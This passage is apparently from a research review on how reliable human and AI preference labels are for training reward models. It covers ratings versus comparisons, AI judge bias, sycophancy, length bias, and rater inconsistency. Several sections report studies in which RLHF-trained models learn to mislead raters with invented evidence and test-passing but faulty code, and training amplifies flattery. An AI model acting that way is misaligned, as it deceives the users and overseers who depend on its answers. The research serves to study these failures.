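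Leniency can't explain this advantage either, because the researchers ranked each expert's scores separately. The advantage probably comes partly from the amount of data. Each expert gave a painting one score per quality but compared it with about 24 others, and the errors in those comparisons partly cancel. The higher kappa on individual pairs suggests that the comparisons themselves were also more consistent, at least partly because many paintings tie on a five-point scale.

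This extra consistency took about 108 hours of expert work in total, compared with about 7 hours for the ratings. The researchers' figures suggest that hiring more raters might have been a better use of the time. A ranking based on one expert's comparisons had an average correlation of .860 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons, while a ranking based on three experts' ratings had a correlation of .910 with the ranking from all five experts' ratings. Rating all the paintings in a category took three experts a combined hour and a half or so, whereas the comparisons took one expert about seven hours. The two correlations aren't strictly comparable because they use different reference rankings.

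The experts also always gave their ratings first, so they already knew the paintings when they compared them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this familiarity may have had some effect. To make the rating task fairer, they had shown the experts reference paintings for each score and kept these available throughout. The final scores use both kinds of judgement. Comparisons determine most of the order, and the paintings with the closest agreement in ratings define what a 2, 3 or 4 means.

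### A matched test with reward models

Agreement between raters matters to developers only as a way to get a reward model that recognizes better answers. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on ratings and comparisons of the same answers. Their raters, who worked through the company Scale AI, first scored both answers to a prompt on a five-point scale for helpfulness and other qualities. Then they chose the better answer and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They couldn't call a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid.

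The researchers tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model should score the better of two answers higher. All the models started from the same version of Llama, Meta's language model.

| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons without strength | 91.5 |
| Comparisons weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then comparisons weighted by strength | 93.7 |

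A further adjustment raised the combined model to 94.1. The ratings did slightly better than plain comparisons, but this gap nearly disappeared when training gave more weight to pairs with a large difference. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters less than using all the information the raters provide. This fits the payment experiment by Whitfill and Slocum, in which training on the amounts gave a squared error 56% smaller than training on the choices alone.

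This is a fair test of what a reward model can learn from each kind of label, but not of ratings and comparisons made independently. The raters scored both answers just before choosing between them, and the strength of their preferences correlated at .90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. The correlation was .55 for Dsouza and Kovatchev's students, who used the two formats at different times. The raters at Scale AI also saw both answers while scoring them, so their ratings were already partly comparisons.

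In 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores, the raters still had a consistent preference. The researchers take this as evidence that comparisons reveal finer differences. That is probably true to some extent, but their method would also find preferences where there were none. Three to five people judged each pair, and the researchers kept the three most similar judgements. If five raters see no difference and each picks one of the two "slightly better" options at random, at least three must pick the same one, so the method will always record a consistent preference. With three raters, it will do so 25% of the time.

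The same selection makes the raters look more reliable. Kappa was .489 for the raw preferences. It rose to .843 when the researchers kept the three most similar judgements and removed pairs on which even those differed widely, and to .878 when they also removed pairs with no overall preference. Discarding doubtful labels is a sensible way to prepare training data, but the final figure measures agreement among the labels that were kept, not how well people agree when they compare answers.

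### AI judges can be easier to mislead with pairs

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI judges are more easily distracted when they compare two answers than when they score one. The judges were four open models, two small and two large, from the Llama and Qwen families.

One of their experiments used questions with three formatting instructions that a program could check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs or including certain keywords. The researchers took answers that followed all three and rewrote them to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering without breaking the instructions. They told the judges to consider only the formatting, so each pair should have been a tie. The judges gave both answers the same score in 85–93% of cases. When they compared the answers directly, they declared a tie in only 2–7% of cases, although ties were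 allowed.

The scores registered real differences between answers when the researchers checked whether scores were more robust only because the judges gave nearly everything the same score. The check used answers that broke one, two or all three of the instructions. With either format, the judges generally identified the better answer when the tone was neutral. When the researchers made the worse answer more assertive, the judges' accuracy in comparisons dropped sharply, especially if that answer broke only one or two instructions, while their accuracy with scores stayed about the same.

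A second experiment used open-ended questions from MT-Bench, a set of conversations for testing assistants. The researchers recorded which answer each judge preferred, rewrote the losing answer in one of the three styles, and asked the judges again. The judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when comparing answers and 9% when scoring them. These switches may not be mistakes, since a more confident or more polite answer could be better to read. But in the formatting experiment, preferring the assertive answer was clearly wrong.

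Tripathi and colleagues' results suggest that comparing answers can increase a bias. When two answers follow the instructions equally well, tone is the most obvious difference between them, and a judge that has to choose between them may base its choice on tone.

The experiments covered only three styles and excluded OpenAI's models, partly because those models had written or edited the test answers. Tripathi and colleagues also suggest testing judges that explain their reasoning before they answer. Their results therefore don't show that stronger judges have the same weakness, or that people do. In the human comparisons that Bansal and colleagues collected, preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, so there was no sign that comparing made people favour length. But those answers were all fairly short, which left little room for such a bias to appear.

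### Why the results differ

The results depend a lot on how close the answers are in quality. Bansal and colleagues found that when ratings and rankings disagreed about a pair, the difference in score was smaller and people comparing the pair were also more likely to disagree with each other. All five answers to each prompt came from the same small model. The paintings, by contrast, came from three broad levels of quality, so many pairs had an obvious winner. When the experts repeated some of their comparisons, they made the same choice 78–93% of the time. Developers who sample both answers from one assistant are likely to have many close pairs, so the less favourable results are more relevant to them.

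AI judges behave similarly. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of good answers, 50 times each. The average scores for the two answers in a pair differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other, yet the judges usually picked a winner. On average, 13.6% of their verdicts went against their own majority choice, but some pairs produced the same winner every time, while verdicts on others were split almost evenly. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that closeness between answers explains why AI judges contradict themselves and disagree with people, and that the close pairs behind most of these disagreements and contradictions often matter least to the overall ranking.

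How ties are treated also affects the results. A coarse scale turns small differences into ties, while a comparison with no tie option makes the judge pick a winner, so the two will conflict even if the judge's opinion never changes. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, found that AI judges' scores and comparisons conflicted in 23–37% of pairs, depending on the model, counting cases where one gave a tie and the other a winner. Using a 100-point scale and averaging over the probabilities that the judge gave to each score reduced the conflicts from 28% to 23% for GPT-4o and from 23% to 15% for a large Llama model. Coarse scoring therefore accounted for only some of the conflicts.

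Instructions and expertise also matter, but their effects are harder to separate. In the painting study, comparisons helped most with overall quality and artistic conception, which are vaguer criteria, and least with colouring. Yet comparisons made little difference when Dsouza and Kovatchev gave their students no definition of quality at all, so vague criteria may not be enough to make comparisons useful. The painting experts may have shared a trained sense of quality that they found hard to express as a number, whereas the students may have had no shared standard for comparisons to reveal.

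When a judge can check a requirement, such as a format or a correct result, by reading a single answer, a second answer adds little useful information and may distract the judge. Tripathi and colleagues recommend scores for such tasks. Comparisons are easier to justify when experienced judges have to rank answers that differ subtly, provided that the gain in consistency is worth the extra time.

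## Experiments on what sways human raters

Factors other than the format of a judgement can also change it. Researchers have made answers more confident, longer or more agreeable to the user, and have limited the time raters get to check them. Some of these changes lead raters to approve wrong answers.

### Confident wording and missed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether an answer's style can hide its mistakes. Five language models summarized news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. The researchers gave them hidden instructions to sound authoritative or uncertain, or to write for an expert or a child. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in 1,500 answers, and the researchers carefully checked 300 for comparison.

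| Style requested | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Answers with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowdworkers missed errors in every style, but they missed the most in assertive answers. They also marked the most errors in the cautious answers, which the researchers found to be the most accurate. Complex language had no such effect. The researchers found fewer errors in the complex answers than in the simple ones, and the crowdworkers marked nearly the same number in both.

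Hosking and colleagues' percentages are rough because they come from only about 60 answers per style, and the researchers acknowledge that their own ratings weren't strictly unbiased. The instructions also changed more than the tone, since cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which left less room for error.

Part of the explanation may be that raters form a general impression of an answer and let it affect their other judgements. As an attention check, the researchers included some answers that belonged to a different prompt. Crowdworkers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them, even though an answer to the wrong question can be true. A confident tone might improve raters' general impression and so make their other judgements more favourable. More assertive answers did better in a separate set of scores for overall quality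 (a correlation of 0.68), though good answers may also sound more assertive.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency of an assistant to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its origin by analysing 15,000 human comparisons from the public Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was friendlier, more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of raters' preferences. But no feature changed the probability of an answer being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

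The same team ran an experiment with 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the Sun looks yellow from space. For each misconception, five crowdworkers compared two answers, one that corrected and explained the mistake and one that endorsed it. The researchers used a reward model to choose each false answer from 4,096 attempts, to make it as convincing as they could. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognize. They had no internet access, and they weren't the users who held the mistaken beliefs, so the experiment tested whether a persuasive falsehood could fool them more than whether they liked being agreed with.

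Agreement is often appropriate, because users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, by having an AI model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer endorsed it. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the percentage in which it was the less agreeable one.

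| Kind of claim | Anthropic dataset | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is small, and in all three datasets the two answers most often agreed with the user equally. Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that this weakens the simple explanation of sycophancy, that raters generally reward flattery. The exception is Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Its voters favoured agreement most strongly when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter.

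One possible reason is that Arena voters judge replies to their own messages, while the crowdworkers behind the Anthropic dataset only imagined that they had written the request. Community Alignment recruited people in five countries for a study of differing values. But the datasets also contain different questions and answers, so the comparison can't establish that the rater's role made the difference.

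### Length and formatting

Longer answers win somewhat more often in several datasets. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that raters preferred the longer answer in 55.7% of comparisons collected for WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions using web searches. On Stack Exchange, a site where people answer technical questions, the longer of two answers had more upvotes 59.6% of the time. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a smaller difference, with preferred answers averaging 956 characters and rejected ones 940.

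Longer answers often contain more, so these figures don't show that raters like length for its own sake. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the answer designed to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original comparisons. The researchers later asked 12 of the raters to judge pairs again with the lengths reversed, but concluded that this could not separate length from substance either. Lengthening an answer can also make it better or worse.

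Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to isolate each feature by having GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate it while changing as little else as possible. In their jargon example, a plain statement that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". For length, jargon, list formatting and sycophancy, three crowdworkers judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided.

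People tended to dislike length that added no substance, preferring the lengthened answer in 33.7% of pairs. They preferred the answer with added jargon in 20.9% of pairs, but preferred lists to ordinary prose in nearly nine out of ten. These were short English exchanges on general topics, and people might judge a long technical explanation differently.

Chatbot Arena's operators publish style-controlled scores, which estimate how often a model would win if both answers had the same style. To calculate these scores, they add terms to the Bradley-Terry formula for differences in length and in features such as lists and headings. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), controlling for length substantially changes the order of the models. However, the adjustment removes credit for useful detail as well as for padding.

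### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

Singhal and colleagues found that even a slight preference for longer answers (55.7%) had a large effect on training. They trained a reward model on the WebGPT labels, and its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. They then used it to train an assistant, whose answers grew from an average of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 230. They compared answers of similar length from before and after training and found that only about 2% of the gain in reward came from anything other than length.

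Length is easy for a reward model to learn. Most of the WebGPT pairs were hard to tell apart, and the reward model gave them close to even odds throughout training. Where it was confident, it mostly favoured the longer answer, even in pairs where the raters had preferred the shorter one. When the researchers balanced the data so that longer answers no longer won more often, the correlation with length disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, which suggests it had learned little else from those labels. The balanced Stack Exchange data worked much better, and produced an assistant that gave shorter answers, which simulated raters preferred.

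Random errors in the labels can make the problem worse. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed some of the labels in the Anthropic dataset before training reward models on it. As the share of reversed labels rose from zero to half, the correlation between score and length increased from 0.16 to 0.39. Noise can obscure subtle signs of quality and leave a reward model relying on obvious ones, such as length.

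Further amplification happens when the assistant trains against the reward model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this step mathematically. In the simplest case, all answers that agree with a user's false belief get one score and all answers that correct it get another. Their equations then reduce to:

odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × exp(β × score gap)

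The score gap is the agreeing answers' score minus the correcting answers' score. β measures how strongly training favors high scores, and is the inverse of the penalty that keeps the assistant close to its starting point. If raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, the gap is 0.2 under the Bradley-Terry model. An assistant that originally agreed half the time will agree 55% of the time at β = 1, 73% at β = 5 and 88% at β = 10. Singhal and colleagues used a penalty of 0.04, which corresponds to β = 25. At that setting, the assistant would agree more than 99% of the time if training reached its mathematical limit, but real training usually stops well before that.

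The result also depends on how often the assistant agreed with the false belief before training. If it agreed 1% of the time, it will still agree less than 3% of the time at β = 5. Real scores vary within each group of answers, so when β is large, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can affect the result more than the average score does. Shapira and colleagues prove that training increases any behaviour that is positively correlated with exp(β × score) among the starting assistant's answers. In their experiments, agreeing answers often scored higher than others. OpenAI gave a broadly similar explanation when it withdrew an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025.

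Optimising for a reward model's scores does not always amplify sycophancy, however. Sharma and colleagues measured three kinds of sycophancy using the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2. Choosing the answer it scored highest, from up to 32, reduced two of them. Reinforcement learning increased two, but the assistant was already sycophantic before this stage, so earlier training must have contributed.

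On the rewritten answers that Bharadwaj and colleagues used, four reward models preferred the lengthened answer in 60.1% of pairs on average, compared with 33.7% for people. They preferred the answer with added jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. In the labels that trained these models, the answer with jargon had won 54.4% of the time when only one answer contained it. From this slight preference, the models learned a much greater tolerance for jargon than people showed when they saw it in isolation.

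This comparison is imperfect because the paper describes the training labels as human choices, but the collection combines several datasets and AI models produced some of the labels. The exaggeration also didn't extend to every feature. The reward models favoured lists about as much as people did and, if anything, favoured sycophantic answers slightly less (AI judges favoured them much more). The researchers reduced the differences by training the reward models on extra pairs in which the worse answer had the exaggerated feature. After this, the reward models preferred longer answers in 45.2% of pairs and jargon in about 23%, and their RewardBench scores fell by only about 0.9%.

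### Raters who judge answers trained to win approval

An assistant trained on human approval may learn to produce errors that people don't notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two small open models. One answered questions about long passages, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. Raters judged whether each answer was correct, without knowing whether it came from the model before or after RLHF.

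Thirty-five people recruited through the freelancing site Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or students, judged answers to the reading questions. They had three minutes for each question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The table shows how often they approved wrong answers, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

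| Task | What the reward was based on | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions | Judgements of similar arguments by people without a time limit | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions | Votes on Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Raters approved more answers after training, but the proportion of correct answers hardly changed. When the reward was based on untimed judgements, the raters' total error rate on the reading questions rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, worse than chance.

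Less effort doesn't explain the result, since raters used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Wen and colleagues looked at the answers and found that the trained model defended wrong choices with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests raters typically wrote. In one example, its program passed every test the rater tried but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3%, but raters could see what was wrong with it.

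The programming reward came from automatic tests chosen to imitate what raters check, so that part of the experiment didn't use human labels in training. Raters gave a confidence level for each answer separately and never compared two answers. Both models were small by current standards. A stronger assistant would get more of these questions right, but its remaining mistakes could be harder to find.

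### Telling taste from error

People are entitled to prefer longer or warmer answers. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that length may be worth rewarding, since a longer answer can be more informative. A user who wants encouragement isn't making a mistake by choosing an encouraging reply. Treating all such preferences as bias would make assistants worse for their users.

The rewriting experiment offers one way to separate the two. If people like a feature even when the rest of the answer stays the same, they probably value the feature itself. This was true of lists but not of length, which suggests that people who choose longer answers in ordinary comparisons are usually looking for the extra content. A reward model that gives padding higher scores therefore does not reflect their preferences. Removing the effect of length entirely would also be a mistake. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites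 research on two methods that do roughly this, in which reward models failed more than twice as often on prompts where raters wanted a longer answer.

Answers to factual questions should be judged on whether they are true. The crowdworkers who checked assertive answers had been asked to mark factual errors, and the raters who approved faulty programs had been asked whether the code was correct, so liking a confident style doesn't excuse their mistakes. When Arena voters prefer an answer that supports a valid claim, they may be recognizing that the claim is right. Their preference for agreement with invalid claims is harder to defend, although people can dispute which moral and personal claims are valid.

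Asking raters to explain their choices has limited value. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of AI answers and then justify their choices. In 200 cases, the justification page showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Participants did not report the switch in 91% of these cases. After choosing between two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star, one participant praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors.

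The result shows that people can give a plausible reason for a choice they never made, so a written justification is weak evidence of what influenced a rater. It doesn't show that the participants had chosen at random. They saw only one answer when they explained their choice and had little reason to suspect a trick, and some of their explanations still matched their original choice.

### More time, expertise and source-checking

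More time, more expertise and better access to sources should help raters catch errors, but these experiments didn't vary the three separately. In Hosking and colleagues' study, the researchers found about eleven times as many factual errors in assertive answers as the crowdworkers did, and probably had advantages in all three. The crowdworkers were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 per pair at a median rate of more than £13 an hour. This implies that they typically spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error, so few of them can have looked up much.

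People who had just used a checklist to look for specific errors gave overall scores that depended somewhat more on those errors than did the scores of people who had judged only overall quality. Training can also change how people compare things. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), participants learned a rule for comparing routes through a simple grid, and their later choices followed the rule more closely. Judging an assistant's answer is much less clear-cut, and such training helps only if the rule is a good one.

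Raters in the reading experiment had three minutes for passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in that time. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit, so careful readers could evidently do the task. But giving people more time when they supply the training labels may not be enough, because an assistant can still exploit the differences between careful judgements and a reward model's imitation of them. In Wen and colleagues' results, approval of wrong answers rose by 24.1 points when the reward model had learned from untimed judgements and by 23.5 points when it had learned from Arena votes.

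The programmers had relevant expertise and could test the code, but in a pilot study they wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The trained model's faulty programs often passed such tests. On checkable tasks, developers can instead reward models for answers that are actually correct. When the researchers did this, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled raters far less often.

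## Audits of preference datasets for inconsistency and disagreement

Researchers can also look for rater error without running an experiment, by auditing the labels developers have already collected. They measure how often raters agree with one another and with themselves, and look for patterns in the raters' choices.

### What an agreement rate shows

Raters who compare two answers usually agree with each other between 60% and 75% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.6% agreement among the raters who supplied InstructGPT's training labels. A second group, hired to check the results, agreed slightly more often (77.3%), although they hadn't taken the screening test, which favoured people who agreed with the researchers.

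Anthropic reported a lower figure in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which introduced the public dataset used in many later studies. Its crowdworkers agreed with its researchers about 63% of the time on about 320 comparisons. This figure doesn't measure agreement among the crowdworkers, so it isn't directly comparable with the InstructGPT figure.

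Agreement depends heavily on the task. It ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task in *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions. In *RMB* (2024), a test for reward models, students agreed 70% of the time about which answer was more helpful and 86% about which was more harmless. Stiennon and colleagues found about 65% agreement for their least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons and 85% for the most proficient on the easiest.

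Random choices would produce 50% agreement, so 73% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.46, and 63% to only 0.26. But very different groups of raters can produce the same 73% agreement. The raters in one group might all agree on 46% of the pairs and guess on the rest. In another, every pair might have a better answer, which each rater independently identifies 84% of the time. In a third, nobody might make mistakes, but 84% of raters have one taste and 16% have the opposite taste.

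More labels help only if raters make independent mistakes. To check whether they do, researchers need to know who gave each label and whether that person would give it again.

### How few people supplied the early data

Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, reviewed 95 papers on training language models with human feedback. They report that 20 people supplied 80% of Anthropic's data and five people supplied half of WebGPT's. Most projects used fewer than 100 people to train or evaluate their models. The raters were overwhelmingly English speakers in the United States, many of them aged 25 to 34. Only nine of the 50 papers on large language models documented their raters well.

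Anthropic's dataset contains about 162,000 comparisons. If the 20 people supplied 80% of them, each made about 6,500. With that many labels, one person's occasional slips hardly matter, but those labels still reflect only 20 people's tastes. If half of all users prefer lists to ordinary prose, a random sample of 20 could easily contain as few as 6 or as many as 14 who do.

The 20 workers weren't a random sample either. Anthropic's researchers selected them mainly for the quality and variety of their conversations with the model, and largely let them decide what "helpful" meant. The researchers hoped that variety and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for the lack of strict checks. They didn't expect workers to check many facts, and found that workers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work.

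### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should find out whether raters' responses are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, in which many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart.

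The researchers describe four kinds of response, with examples from PRISM, whose participants scored answers on a 100-point scale. In 44 cases, a participant scored the same model's identical answer to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. The researchers sorted these cases by hand.

| Kind of response | What it means | Example, with one person's scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
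| Non-attitude | The rater has no real opinion but responds anyway | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misunderstands the task or isn't paying attention | An answer that only repeats the prompt: 47 and 1 | 4 |
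| Genuine preference | The rater has a real opinion, though it may not be settled | An answer agreeing with a claim about people who lead insurrections: 63 and 85 | 1 |

The researchers classified only inconsistent scores, so the table doesn't show that 25 of every 44 responses are non-attitudes. The categories also depend on the researchers' judgement about whether anyone could plausibly have an opinion on the answer. They counted all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but a person who gives a greeting 10 points one day and 100 the next may be clicking carelessly. Someone who has no opinion about a greeting may also still have one about medical advice.

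To measure how common inconsistency is, the researchers looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. They found that 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent in PRISM, and 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of prompts without seeing any answers.

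However, many of these differences were reasonable, since people may well give different scores to different answers. In PRISM, all but one of the 136 pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. In an appendix, the same 15-point test gives a rate of 55% on a much larger set of PRISM pairs. The rate is nearly the same for loosely similar prompts as for identical ones, which suggests that it mostly reflects something other than unstable opinions, perhaps differences between the answers.

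The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. It comes from seven pairs of prompts, only three of which the researchers considered equivalent. In each of the other four, they expected people to find one prompt more harmful. For example, they expected a question about the personal details a school keeps on its pupils to seem more harmful than one about how it records grades. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs of scores differed in the direction the researchers expected.

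The three pairs of equivalent prompts are better evidence. People scored the two prompts in a pair within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across all raters, the average scores for these two prompts differed by 15 points. Some of the effect of the wording was therefore shared across raters, so averaging their scores wouldn't remove it. Raters may also have seen a real difference, since only one of the prompts mentions ignoring alarms.

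### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the prompts in PluriHarms. If so, safety verdicts can depend heavily on which raters a developer keeps.

The researchers filtered raters using a different measure from the 15-point test. They compared how much each rater's scores varied among prompts on the same theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied among random sets of prompts the rater had scored. They called raters inconsistent if their scores varied nearly as much within a theme as across themes. They then simulated panels of five raters, counting a score above 50 as a vote for "harmful", and compared panels drawn from everyone with panels drawn only from the more consistent half.

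The details make the 18.6% hard to interpret. According to the paper's appendix, the verdict flipped for 17 prompts when the panels included only the more consistent half of the raters, and for 11 prompts when they included only the less consistent half. If the dataset has about 150 prompts, the 18.6% combines both counts, and removing the less consistent half flipped only about 11% of verdicts. The paper also doesn't report how many verdicts would flip after removing half of the raters at random. Some surely would, because small panels are unstable when opinion is closely divided.

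Filtering may also have removed a point of view. The more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, and Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgements make verdicts more permissive. But a rater who thinks the harm in a privacy question depends on the details might give 5 to one question and 95 to another. The filter would count this rater as less consistent than someone who considers nearly every privacy question dangerous, although the first rater's opinion may be stable and they may even be the better judge.

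Researchers could settle this by asking people to score the same prompts again, but PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts. The paper also leaves open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

All of these data are scores, but most preference labels come from comparisons. A stricter mood can lower a rater's scores without changing their order, so the 15-point test could exaggerate how unstable comparisons are. Still, in the small study of memory described earlier, people who repeated their comparisons after three days made the same choice only 68% of the time.

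Despite these problems, Ghafouri and colleagues sensibly recommend showing each rater a few items twice. They estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add only $250 to a $5,000 project. These repeats would catch raters who answer at random, but not raters who consistently interpret the question differently from each other. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both will pass the test and still disagree.

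### Four causes of disagreement

Raters may disagree because some are careless, because the instructions are unclear or the prompt is ambiguous, or because they have different values or tastes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, tried to find out which causes are most common. They studied MultiPref, in which four people compared each pair of answers, and HelpSteer2, in which three to five people scored both answers. They left out pairs on which raters had at most slight preferences, and found that raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

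The researchers then read samples of these pairs and assigned one or more causes to each. The table shows some of the ten causes they used.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one valid interpretation | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
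| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from people's individual preferences and not from mistakes by raters. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because they inferred the causes from the prompts and answers instead of asking the raters. If one answer has 356 words and the other has 53, length is an obvious explanation for a disagreement, but one of the raters may have been clicking at random. Carelessness wasn't one of their ten causes, so they could hardly have found that it was common.

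In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters strongly preferred one answer while others strongly preferred the other. This is a stronger sign of real disagreement, because raters who saw little difference between the answers, or couldn't decide, would presumably be more likely to choose a weak preference or a tie.

Unclear instructions are easier to study because researchers can change them. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave a single overall preference had to decide how much helpfulness and safety should each count, and they agreed with each other 61.7% of the time. When the researchers asked about the two qualities separately, agreement rose to 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety.

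More detailed instructions don't always help, however. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, describe a scheme for classifying violence on television that UCLA researchers designed with a strong focus on high agreement. They achieved it, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The instructions had made the judgements more reliable but less valid.

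Careful raters who have the same values can disagree when a prompt is ambiguous. One prompt in HelpSteer2 is "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is database software). One answer describes the server in the first person, and the other displays a command prompt and waits for input. Both interpretations are reasonable, and only the user knows which was intended.

Other prompts are clear but have many good answers. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked three people to estimate how ten others would split between the two answers in each of 150 pairs, then compared these estimates with a popular reward model's predictions. The correlation was 0.80 when the prompt had one correct answer and 0.57 when it had several. The test was small and relied on guesses about other people's preferences, but it suggests that reward models are less accurate at predicting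 how opinion divides on open questions.

Raters sometimes disagree because the answers are about equally good. Ziegler and colleagues saw significant disagreement even among raters who understood the task similarly and were trying to be consistent. They attributed it to questions with no clear right answer, especially when the two texts were similar.

### Hidden patterns in what raters choose

Zhang and colleagues looked at pairs of answers that divided raters. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched whole datasets for features that predict which answer is chosen, without deciding in advance what those features would be. They trained a small neural network to break the difference between two answers into 32 features, about four of which apply to a typical pair. An AI model then described each feature in words, and the researchers estimated how much each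 feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen, holding length constant.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Anthropic dataset | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
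| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |

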